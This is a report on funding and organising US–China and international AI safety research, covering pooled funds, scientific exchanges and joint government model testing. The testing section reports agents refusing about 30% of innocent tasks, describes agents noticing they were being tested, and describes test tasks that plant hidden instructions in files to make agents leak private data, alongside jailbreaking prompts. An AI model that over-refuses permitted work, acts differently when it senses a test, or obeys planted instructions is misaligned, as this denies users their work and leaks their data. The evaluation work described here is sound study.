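The simplest way to fund shared research is for one state to run a fund that accepts foreign applicants. The host state chooses the projects and writes the contracts, so foreign researchers have to accept its terms. Its taxpayers also pay for laboratories abroad, which is hard to defend when the laboratory is in a rival state.

Parallel national calls avoid this problem because two governments agree on a topic and each pays only its own researchers. The American NSF and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) used this arrangement in the late 2010s for research on environmental sustainability. It requires little trust, but a joint project may need approval from both agencies. If each agency funds 20% of applications and they decide independently, only 4% of joint projects are funded by both. A joint panel solves this, but each government then gives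 up some control over what it funds.

In a pooled fund, several backers pay for projects chosen through a single selection process. The backers have to trust the administrator and each other, because if one backer withdraws, the others may be left with commitments they can't afford.

In-kind support, such as computing credits or access to a model, requires the least from the giver, who can usually withdraw it. It is also the easiest to overvalue. If a company donates cloud credits with a list price of £5 million, researchers use 60% of them, and providing the computing costs the company 40% of the list price, then the researchers receive computing worth £3 million at list price and the company spends £1.2 million.

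### The Alignment Project

The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, which combines several of these forms. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 to fund research on making advanced AI behave as intended. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) put the project's initial backing at over £15 million. The backers included a Canadian government institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Schmidt Sciences. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, but the announcement does not make clear whether the £15 million includes them.

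In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and others joined the UK's AI alignment project, and its total funding rose to £27 million. OpenAI's share was $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

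More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied to the Alignment Project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applicants. The 60 projects are in eight countries, and if the whole £27 million is for them, they receive an average of £450,000 each. They include work by economists at Yale and MIT on designing rules and incentives for AI systems, and a project by LawZero, a nonprofit whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute has rules on conflicts of interest, but a fund shared by rival states would benefit from also publishing who recused themselves from which decisions.

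Each shortlisted team worked with an expert from the institute to improve its proposal, and that expert could not sit on the final assessment panel. This arrangement is worth copying because it let a team from an unfamiliar country get help without giving it an advocate among the judges.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that funded researchers keep their intellectual property but must give the project a free worldwide licence to use it. Companies may receive investment in exchange for shares. Funders decide on any publication restrictions case by case. A restriction could bring the work back under export control, so an American partner should get any restrictions in writing before starting.

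The project normally pays monthly in arrears. A team that spends £30,000 a month and waits two months for each payment would have spent £90,000 by the time the first one was due to arrive. If new sanctions blocked payments at that point, its university would bear the loss. Paying each quarter in advance would shift the risk of losing that £90,000 to the funder. For a first project between rivals, shorter payment periods are probably the best compromise.

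OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process, but the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says each backer may score applications by its own criteria and set its own contract terms. The pool is therefore less unified than a single headline sum implies.

Its future is also uncertain. In February the AI Security Institute promised to open applications for a second round in the summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, but that it still expected to offer other academic grants.

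### Other funds, and who can apply

The Alignment Project's rules allow researchers at Chinese universities to apply. It accepts teams from any country, subject to due diligence and anti-money-laundering checks. A university is eligible if its own country's main research agency can fund it, so any university with NSFC grants should qualify. In practice, however, an American backer may be unable or unwilling to pay a Chinese institution, and credits for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are of little use in mainland China, where neither company offers access.

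Britain's smaller programmes differ in who can receive grants. The Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The institute's systemic safety grants, for protecting institutions such as banks and hospitals from AI failures, go only to British organisations, though these may include foreign partners. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the government earmarked £8.5 million for these grants, but only £4 million was for the first phase. The rest depended on later phases. The first phase produced 20 grants of up to £200,000, so it cost at most £4 million.

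Companies dominate the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in October 2023. The first round of grants went to researchers the fund had approached. In the second, it chose 11 teams from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025). Recipients include Apollo Research and Faculty AI in London and the University of Toronto, but no Chinese institution. The Meridian Institute administered the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. Through this industry body, the companies now manage a fund that pays for independent tests of their own models. A Chinese government or foundation would probably want a more neutral administrator.

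Canada funds mostly its own researchers. A government-funded research programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten of these projects received one-year grants of C$100,000 each, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), so the other two shared C$1.4 million. Some later projects have collaborators at American institutions such as Cornell.

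In 2022, Singapore announced S$50 million for a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre became the country's AI safety institute in 2024, but it also works on subjects such as privacy, so counting the full sum as AI safety funding would overstate the amount.

Chinese funding is the hardest to trace. EconoTimes described independent funding for the field as unclear, and some state support presumably comes through the general budgets of universities and the Shanghai AI Lab. Foreigners can apply to the NSFC's fund for international scientists, but they must work at a host institution in mainland China. An American who took such a post would have to disclose it when applying for US federal grants. The fund therefore suits researchers who want to move to China much better than those who want to collaborate from abroad.

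### The 2024 pledges

The main attempt at parallel funding among governments came in November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members agreed on a research agenda for synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and other media. Governments and foundations pledged "more than $11 million" for this research, and NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the individual pledges.

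| Funder | Pledge | Counted for one year |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8m for one fiscal year | $3.80m |
| Knight Foundation | $3m | $3.00m |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year for four years | $1.80m |
| Australia | A$2.2m a year | $1.42m |
| AI Safety Fund | $1m | $1.00m |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | $0.25m |
| Total | | $11.27m |

The total matches the headline figure only if it includes just one year of South Korea's money. Including all four years brings it to $16.67 million, so two careful people could report very different sums from the same list.

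The list also shows that double counting is one problem with pledges. The AI Safety Fund pledged $1 million out of the $10 million it already had, so adding the two announced amounts counts that $1 million twice.

Another is relabelling, in which a funder presents existing or broader spending as new money for the cause. USAID's $3.8 million was for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries, and research on synthetic content was only one part of that. Australia described its contribution as annual spending by its national science agency, and NIST's list doesn't show whether any of it was new. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals on synthetic content, but none of the 11 project titles in its second round mentions the subject. Titles are weak evidence of what a project covers, and the fund had described its pledge as supporting "safeguards in the design, use, and evaluation of AI models",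 which could cover almost any safety project.

The most visible damage came when the Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, two months after the pledge. USAID stopped running aid programmes that July. If it had paid none of its share by then, the total fell by a third, to $7.47 million. Nobody seems to have published a joint account of what each funder eventually paid, so readers cannot tell whether the others paid more of what they pledged.

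### A ledger for the Alignment Project

A ledger with one row for each backer makes these problems easier to spot. Its four columns are the sum announced, the sum in signed contracts, the sum paid to researchers, and the part of that payment that crossed a border. The table applies this to the Alignment Project, using the funders' own announcements.

| | Announced | Contracted | Paid | Paid across a border |
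|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fund | Over £27m | Unknown; over £27m "awarded" | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's share | $7.5m | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Canada's share | C$1m | About C$660,000 | At most about C$660,000 | Probably nothing |

In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it would contribute C$1 million to the British project. A week later, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) described the sum as up to C$1 million, specifically for Canadian research. The awards followed in February 2026. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four projects with C$165,000 each for one year, or C$660,000 in total. The project leaders all work at the University of Toronto or the University of Alberta.

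CIFAR may use the other C$340,000 to extend projects for a second year, which would cover two of the four at the same rate, or to pay for administration or computing. A reader of the first announcement would reasonably have expected C$1 million to leave Canada, but apparently none of it did. Canada was funding its own researchers in parallel with Britain. That is a good way to cooperate, and between the United States and China it may be the only legal one for some partners. A zero in the last column is therefore a failure only if the funder promised to send money abroad.

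The contracts are harder to confirm. The Government of Canada's public register, *Grants and Contributions*, includes an agreement with CIFAR for AI safety research, but its reference number dates from late 2024, before the Alignment Project existed, so the agreement probably covers the wider programme.

Awards in eight countries don't prove that money crossed borders either. Several went to Stanford. British money would have to cross the Atlantic to pay for them, but OpenAI's grant could reach Stanford without leaving the United States, because Renaissance Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, helps administer it.

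Projects can also be counted twice. CIFAR includes the four Canadian projects in its 16, and they are presumably also among the Alignment Project's 60. If so, the two programmes fund 72 different projects, not 76.

Some funders already publish the information required for a ledger. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the Alignment Project's backers, lists the dates and values of its contracts and grants over £25,000 (ARIA, 2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* separates the $19.01 million it recommended from the $3.99 million already distributed. British government departments also publish individual payments above £25,000, but this can miss long projects. A £450,000 grant paid monthly over 12 months would appear as payments of £37,500, but if it were spread over 24 months, each payment would be £18,750 and fall below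 the threshold.

An organiser should therefore ask each backer for the four figures once a year, and name a backer in the announcement only if it agrees to provide them. The ledger should have separate rows for cash and in-kind support. Sums should stay in their original currency, since a change in the exchange rate can otherwise look like a late payment or a new pledge. If a backer won't give a figure, the organiser should enter "unknown", because a zero would suggest that the backer had paid nothing.

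### Pledges of a fixed share

Some scientists have asked for a share of spending instead of a fixed sum. In October 2023 a group that included Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. Funding set as a share grows with the industry, whereas a fixed sum such as £27 million becomes less significant as companies spend more on capabilities.

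But it is much harder to check. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research, including $100 million on a dedicated safety team and $900 million on training its models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Its safety share is 3% if only the team counts and 33% if the training counts too. The company could meet the demand by changing its definition of safety spending, without doing any more research.

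Computing costs cause a similar problem. Suppose another company spends $600 million on research staff and $2.4 billion on computing. If safety receives a third of the staff budget but only 2% of the computing budget, it gets about 8% of the total. The company could still truthfully say that a third of its research payroll goes to safety.

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this type in July 2023, when it promised to give a new safety team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That amount was fixed, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power, citing people familiar with its work.

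No leading developer or government appears to publish figures that would let outsiders check whether it meets the one-third target. Counts of papers can't replace these figures, because a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or several million. A useful disclosure would list spending on staff and computing separately, under both a narrow and a broad definition of safety, and an auditor would confirm the figures. Companies may refuse to reveal their total budgets to competitors, but they could show the totals to the auditor and publish only the percentages.

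## Organising scientific exchanges between rival states

Two teams with parallel funding may know little about each other's work. An exchange puts them in contact, either at a meeting of a few days or through a longer visit to the other side's laboratory. Researchers from the United States and China have met this way many times since 2019, but critics argue that these exchanges have mostly produced statements.

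### What a meeting adds to papers

Papers leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people don't write down, often because they don't realise it matters. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case involving Russian and Western laboratories. Physicists in Moscow had reported that a sapphire crystal, once set vibrating, keeps going for an exceptionally long time, which is useful for detecting gravitational waves. Western laboratories failed to repeat the measurement for about 20 years. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other. The Glasgow group had learned, among other things, how lightly to grease the thread that held the crystal.

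AI testing also depends on practical know-how. Two teams can get quite different scores from the same model and questions because one of them knows how to phrase the instructions or which failures come from faulty software. They can often find the cause in an afternoon by working together in person. Participants should check beforehand whether export rules let them share this know-how.

Meetings can also correct false beliefs. In China, Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and it reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An American who assumes that nobody in China tests models for severe risks will see no point in cooperating. Foreign researchers can read the findings online, but in person they can ask how the tests worked and what the report left out.

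Researchers who meet can agree on priorities, so that they don't all work on the same popular problem. They also learn whom to call in a crisis, for example when an AI agent from one country breaks into a system in the other. A contact helps only if their employer allows them to answer, which is one reason governments are also discussing an official channel.

### The Singapore exchange

The best-documented case is the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has organised twice. Each meeting led to a research agenda, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Both list the contributors and their employers.

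| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 people, 2 of them based in China | 14 people, 5 of them based in China |
| American developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
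| Main research areas | 3 | 4 |

In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, Concordia AI and state-backed laboratories. The most important change in 2026 was that employees of Chinese companies that build and sell models helped to revise the text, though DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still missing. No one from the US federal government is listed as a contributor in either year, but two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, contributed in 2026.

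Some contributors worked for organisations on the American Entity List, such as Huawei. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had been on the list for about a month when one of its researchers contributed in 2025. An organiser should tell American researchers beforehand who will attend, so that they know to discuss only published work.

**How the text was written.** In 2025 the committee prepared a draft from the first *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. It sent the draft to everyone attending, then revised it over several rounds of written comments and in-person discussion. The 2026 committee updated the earlier text in much the same way. This is probably the only practical way for a hundred people to write a technical document in a few days, but it gives whoever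 writes the first draft a lot of influence. All contributors took part as individuals, so Huawei, for example, hasn't committed itself to anything.

The 2025 agenda covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Its topics include measuring risk more precisely, letting outsiders test a model without being able to steal it, and checking that a system meets its specification. It also marks some topics as "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that competitors would gain from sharing. One such area is a threshold for unacceptable risk, such as a model's ability to give substantial help with cyberattacks. The idea of areas of mutual interest comes from Bucknall and colleagues, and the agenda compares it to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information.

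In 2026 the contributors added society's resilience to AI failures and misuse as a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. They gave more attention to models that recognise when they are being tested and to developers' use of AI to supervise other AI. They also added a companion report on AI agents with ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

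The new priorities for open-weight models look particularly suitable for joint work, since both sides can study the same models. The contributors estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, depending on the capability. They recommended testing what a model can do after being deliberately retrained for harm. They also recommended filtering dangerous material out of training data, which they considered the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

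However, both agendas cover most of technical AI safety research, and the 2026 contributors acknowledge that they don't all agree on how to rank their objectives. A funder could cite either agenda in support of almost any safety project, so a citation wouldn't show that the agenda had changed the funder's mind.

In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said Singapore was "encouraged by offers of funding" for research projects in the agenda. She didn't name the funders, and none seems to have come forward publicly since. No laboratory appears to have announced that it changed its research because of either edition. Britain's Alignment Project began three months after the first meeting and covers some of the same problems, but Singapore's draft drew partly on the British institute's own agenda, so Britain may have influenced Singapore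 rather than the reverse.

The clearest action came from the host, Singapore. During the 2026 exchange it announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers and updated its guidance on AI agents with case studies from companies including Tencent, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Both could help businesses use AI more safely, but they have little to do with joint research on severe risks, and Singapore might have introduced them without the exchange.

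### Other kinds of exchange

The **International Dialogues on AI Safety** are smaller meetings of more senior people. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. Later ones took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises the dialogues with local partners, and each has ended with a joint statement.

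In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines", including a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously. They presented these to senior Chinese officials the next day. The organisers' own account, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, says the officials were enthusiastic, but no government seems to have adopted the red lines as a set. The Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 dealt with AI deception and also led to meetings with officials and with executives of Chinese technology companies.

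The London statement of April 2026 is more specific. Its signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Outsiders can check the prediction by April 2027, which is unusual for a statement of this kind.

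**The *International AI Safety Report*** is a review of the evidence, so its contributors can work together without all meeting in one place. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts writing the report had full control over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues. The US government commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Bengio called this largely symbolic, in remarks quoted in Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). The report's clearest effect on other exchanges was to supply much of the material for Singapore's agenda. Rivals can learn what is already known from a review, but they gain little tacit knowledge from it.

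**Track-two dialogues.** Brookings and Tsinghua University bring together experts on AI and national security. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit this dialogue with helping to prepare the American and Chinese governments' first AI talks in May 2024. This may be the most important effect claimed for an unofficial AI dialogue, but it is hard to verify, because MacCarthy is affiliated with Brookings and the two presidents had already agreed in November 2023 to hold such talks. It is easier to confirm that the experts kept meeting after the official dialogue stopped, and in 2026 Brookings published a report on risks from criminals and other non-state actors.

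**Workshops for governance scholars.** The Safe AI Forum toured Chinese universities in March 2026. It met more than 20 Chinese and American experts at Peking University on 3 March, according to iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026), then visited Tsinghua on 6 March and Fudan University in Shanghai on 10 March. Nearly 20 people attended the Fudan workshop. Most were specialists in law, policy or international relations, so the workshop could help prepare for a technical exchange but not replace one. One talk compared ways for the United States and China to verify each other's claims about frontier AI, through oversight, technical proof or shared infrastructure. CGAIG, one of the organisers, reported a "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions" in *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) but didn't say what the actions were.

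**Forums at large conferences.** Concordia AI holds a safety forum at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, which President Xi attended in 2026. At the 2024 forum, Bengio presented the interim version of the international report, and a Shanghai official spoke about the city's plans for testing large models, according to Concordia AI. Speakers can reach officials and companies that would not attend a small workshop. But people rarely admit failures or change their minds in public, so most useful conversations happen elsewhere.

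Fellowships and visits are the best way to pass on tacit knowledge. A researcher who spends three months in another laboratory sees how its staff choose experiments and what they do when one fails. But these exchanges reach very few people, and visa and export rules affect them more than any other format. Visiting a university to work on open-weight models avoids many of the problems with these rules. The host should choose someone who will return to an active research team, since a student about to leave the field will have nobody to pass the knowledge on to.

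### The Chinese counterpart

The obvious organisation for foreign AI safety institutes to approach in China is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese institutions launched it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether the association signals a serious national commitment or is "mostly talk".

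The association is at least active in dialogues. Its experts and experts from CAICT joined the Safe AI Forum's meeting at Tsinghua in March 2026, according to the university's institute for AI governance (I-AIIG, 2026). But the association is a network, so one of its members would have to do any technical work. A foreign partner should ask early on which member that would be, who can sign an agreement and who would see confidential results. It also has to check that member against the sanctions and export lists, because a member may be listed even if the association is not.

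For some purposes, individual scientists may be more useful contacts than the association. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab and sits on Singapore's committee, also chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety. One of its vice-chairs, Wei Kai of CAICT, signed the Shanghai dialogue's statement. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou suggested that countries explore ways to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Some participants are therefore in a position to act on what they hear, though this doesn't prove that the dialogues gave Zhou the idea.

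### How nuclear scientists influenced policy

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the International Dialogues with the Pugwash Conferences, which shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons.

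The American and Soviet governments wanted to ban nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union resisted letting foreign inspectors look for secret underground explosions. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, scientists from both countries proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could do part of the inspectors' job. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The detectors offered a technical solution to part of the dispute, but the governments still couldn't reach a political agreement on inspections. The United States wanted more than Khrushchev had offered, and the treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

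From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash and in a smaller related group that defences against nuclear missiles would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Most Soviet participants disagreed at first, and the Soviet premier rejected the same argument from the American defence secretary in 1967. In 1972, however, the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The scientists' discussions probably helped to change opinions in Moscow, although the defences were also expensive and didn't work very well.

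Contacts between weapons laboratories led to more practical results. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of American and Russian nuclear laboratories visited each other's sites. Some of their scientists already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The laboratories began joint physics experiments in 1993. In 1994 the US Energy Department allowed its laboratories to work directly with Russian ones to protect nuclear material from theft, while a separate programme between the two governments was making slow progress. The laboratories installed detectors and better systems for tracking material, and the work grew into a programme that improved security at dozens of sites. Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after the two countries fell out over Ukraine.

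American laboratories tried a similar exchange with China in the mid-1990s. The two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended the next year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. This is the most worrying precedent for an AI exchange, because a scandal about a different subject ended useful work that both sides considered safe.

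### Whether these meetings are only talk

The critics are largely right about joint research. The table lists the most concrete results of each exchange.

| Exchange | What participants produced | What others did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore exchange | Two research agendas and ten principles for AI agents | Unnamed funders offered money |
| International Dialogues | Five statements | Chinese officials met the scientists |
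| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Shared analysis of security risks | Governments held talks in 2024, perhaps partly as a result |
| Pugwash | Proposals on test detection and missile defence | Khrushchev offered automatic stations; governments limited missile defences |
| American and Russian laboratories | Joint experiments and security equipment | Governments paid for about 20 years of work |

None of the AI exchanges has produced a publicly documented joint experiment. But the oldest is only about seven years old, and the Pugwash discussions of missile defence had gone on for eight years when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed. The American and Russian laboratories got results faster, partly because the Americans had money, the Russians needed it, and both feared the theft of nuclear material. An AI exchange is likely to work best where both sides already want the same practical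 result.

Meetings are also fairly cheap. If 100 participants cost £4,000 each, a meeting costs £400,000, slightly less than the Alignment Project's average grant. If the resulting agenda made a £27 million fund 2% more useful, the gain would be worth £540,000. Nobody has measured whether any agenda has had such an effect, which is a reason to keep costs low and track results rather than assume that the meetings are worth the money.

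### Planning an exchange

The organiser first chooses a host country. A third country such as Singapore makes it easier for both sides to attend, but it will have its own aims. Teo said openly that Singapore wants to attract AI companies by becoming a trusted place to develop the technology. If the meeting is in one of the rival states, a local co-host can explain the meeting to the authorities and vouch for the visitors.

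A technical meeting usually works better with 40 people than with 100. If each person has time for 12 half-hour conversations in two days, about 31% of all possible pairs will talk in a group of 40, but only 12% in a group of 100. People also tend to spend much of that time with colleagues they already know, so the organiser should arrange some conversations between the two sides in advance. Most participants should be researchers who run experiments themselves, and each side also needs someone with the authority to approve a joint project. If interpreters wait for each speaker to finish before translating, discussions take roughly twice as long, so the schedule has to allow for this.

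"AI safety" is too broad a topic for a two-day meeting. A better one would be how to tell whether an open-weight model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This fits the 2026 agenda and doesn't require access to anyone's private model. Both sides could test the same model beforehand and spend the meeting working out why their results differ. The organiser still has to check the plan against the four risks of cooperation.

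Many dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This protects a researcher who criticises their own employer or government. It doesn't keep technical information secret or relax export controls. The simplest policy is to keep people's names confidential and discuss only technical material that its owners have cleared for publication.

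If an exchange aims to influence governments, a joint statement is useful because the signatories' names carry weight. For researchers, a short list of disagreements, each with an experiment that could settle it, may be more valuable. The organiser should agree on the type of output before sending invitations, since some people can join a discussion but need their employer's permission to sign anything.

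Follow-up work should have its own budget from the start. An organiser with £250,000 could spend £160,000 on a meeting of 40 people and keep £90,000 for three follow-up projects of £30,000 each. Every project should have a named researcher on each side and a date for reporting back. The money could pay for a visit or a few months of a student's time. If sanctions or grant rules prevent one side from paying the other, each can pay for its own half.

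### Signs that an exchange is failing

Exchanges can end up with the same few people attending every time. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai dialogue's statement in 2025, 21 had signed an earlier one, and six had signed all four. At the Singapore exchange, only about 36 of the roughly 120 people named in the 2026 agenda had also contributed in 2025, although all eight members of the original committee stayed on. Some continuity helps because trust takes time to develop, but if two-thirds of the places go to people who have been before, the exchange reaches few new laboratories and depends heavily on a handful of senior scientists, several of whom are past normal retirement age. An organiser could reserve half the places for newcomers and ask each regular participant to bring a younger colleague.

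Exchanges can also produce a series of statements without any projects. A year after each meeting, the organiser should ask participants what they have done with someone from the other side that they wouldn't otherwise have done. Joint papers, visits, shared code and even a corrected test all count. If they have only met again at another conference, the next budget should go to fellowships or small grants.

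Diplomats, lobbyists and policy staff may gradually replace researchers at these exchanges. Each change can seem reasonable, because a company can spare its head of policy for three days more easily than its best engineer, and the head of policy is less likely to reveal anything. The organiser can check for this by asking how many people in the room could run the experiment under discussion. If nobody could, the meeting may still be useful for diplomacy, but it needs a different agenda.

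## Joint testing and official talks between governments

Scientists at an exchange can agree on how to test a model, but only governments can order their institutes to run the test together, or respond officially when an AI system causes trouble abroad. A network of government institutes has run joint tests since 2024, without China. The United States and China have held official talks about AI, with long gaps between them, but have not tested a model together.

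### How a joint test works

The network has published three joint tests, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. An exercise on languages and cybersecurity followed in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The network seems to have published none since.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise in enough detail for others to repeat it. The organisers took 699 English prompts from public test sets, covering five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property theft, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They then chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

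The choice of languages depended on which institutes had native speakers. The final ten included English, Mandarin, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's institute then ran all the prompts on both models using its Moonshot software.

A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People at each institute also judged the answers in their own languages, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed. The discrepancy rate, the share of answers on which they differed, shows how far testers can rely on an AI judge. Australia and Japan also reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the scores.

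Testing agents takes more work because they take actions as well as answer questions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the institutes wrote or adapted 132 simulated tools for each language, such as a fake bank transfer or file search. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send someone's private data to a stranger. Singapore led this strand, on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led another on cyberattacks.

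| | Languages | Agents (fraud and data leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Two open-weight | One closed, one open-weight |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average share of acceptable results | 85% and 74% | About 46% and 23% |
| Discrepancy between people and AI judges | Up to 19% | 15–36% and 23–41% |

### What the scores mean

The institutes found that models are somewhat less safe in most other languages than in English, though usually by no more than 10 to 15 percentage points. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages, which surprised the testers. AI judges often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice.

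The much lower scores for agents are harder to interpret. Agents failed around 30% of the innocent tasks in English because they refused to do them or, sometimes, because they couldn't use the tools. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and a more capable model could score higher without being any less willing to commit fraud.

The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Seah and colleagues sensibly treat the scores as secondary and concentrate on what the institutes learned about testing. For example, agents noticed that they were in a simulation in at least two English cases for one model and five for the other. This happened partly because the tools were unrealistic, so the institutes recommend copying the formats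 of real software.

One Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which judged the answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. Such differences would matter even more between rival states. American and Chinese testers would disagree far more often if the prompts dealt with political speech, so they would do better to start with acts that are crimes in both countries, such as fraud.

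Although these exercises were called joint, Singapore ran most of the tests, while the other participants mainly translated prompts and judged answers. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept results from tests that only the other had run. The Australian and Japanese reruns are a better model because each institute could compare its own scores with Singapore's.

### Who belongs, and where China stands

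In their founding mission statement, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to share their most relevant research "as appropriate", which leaves each free to withhold anything. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

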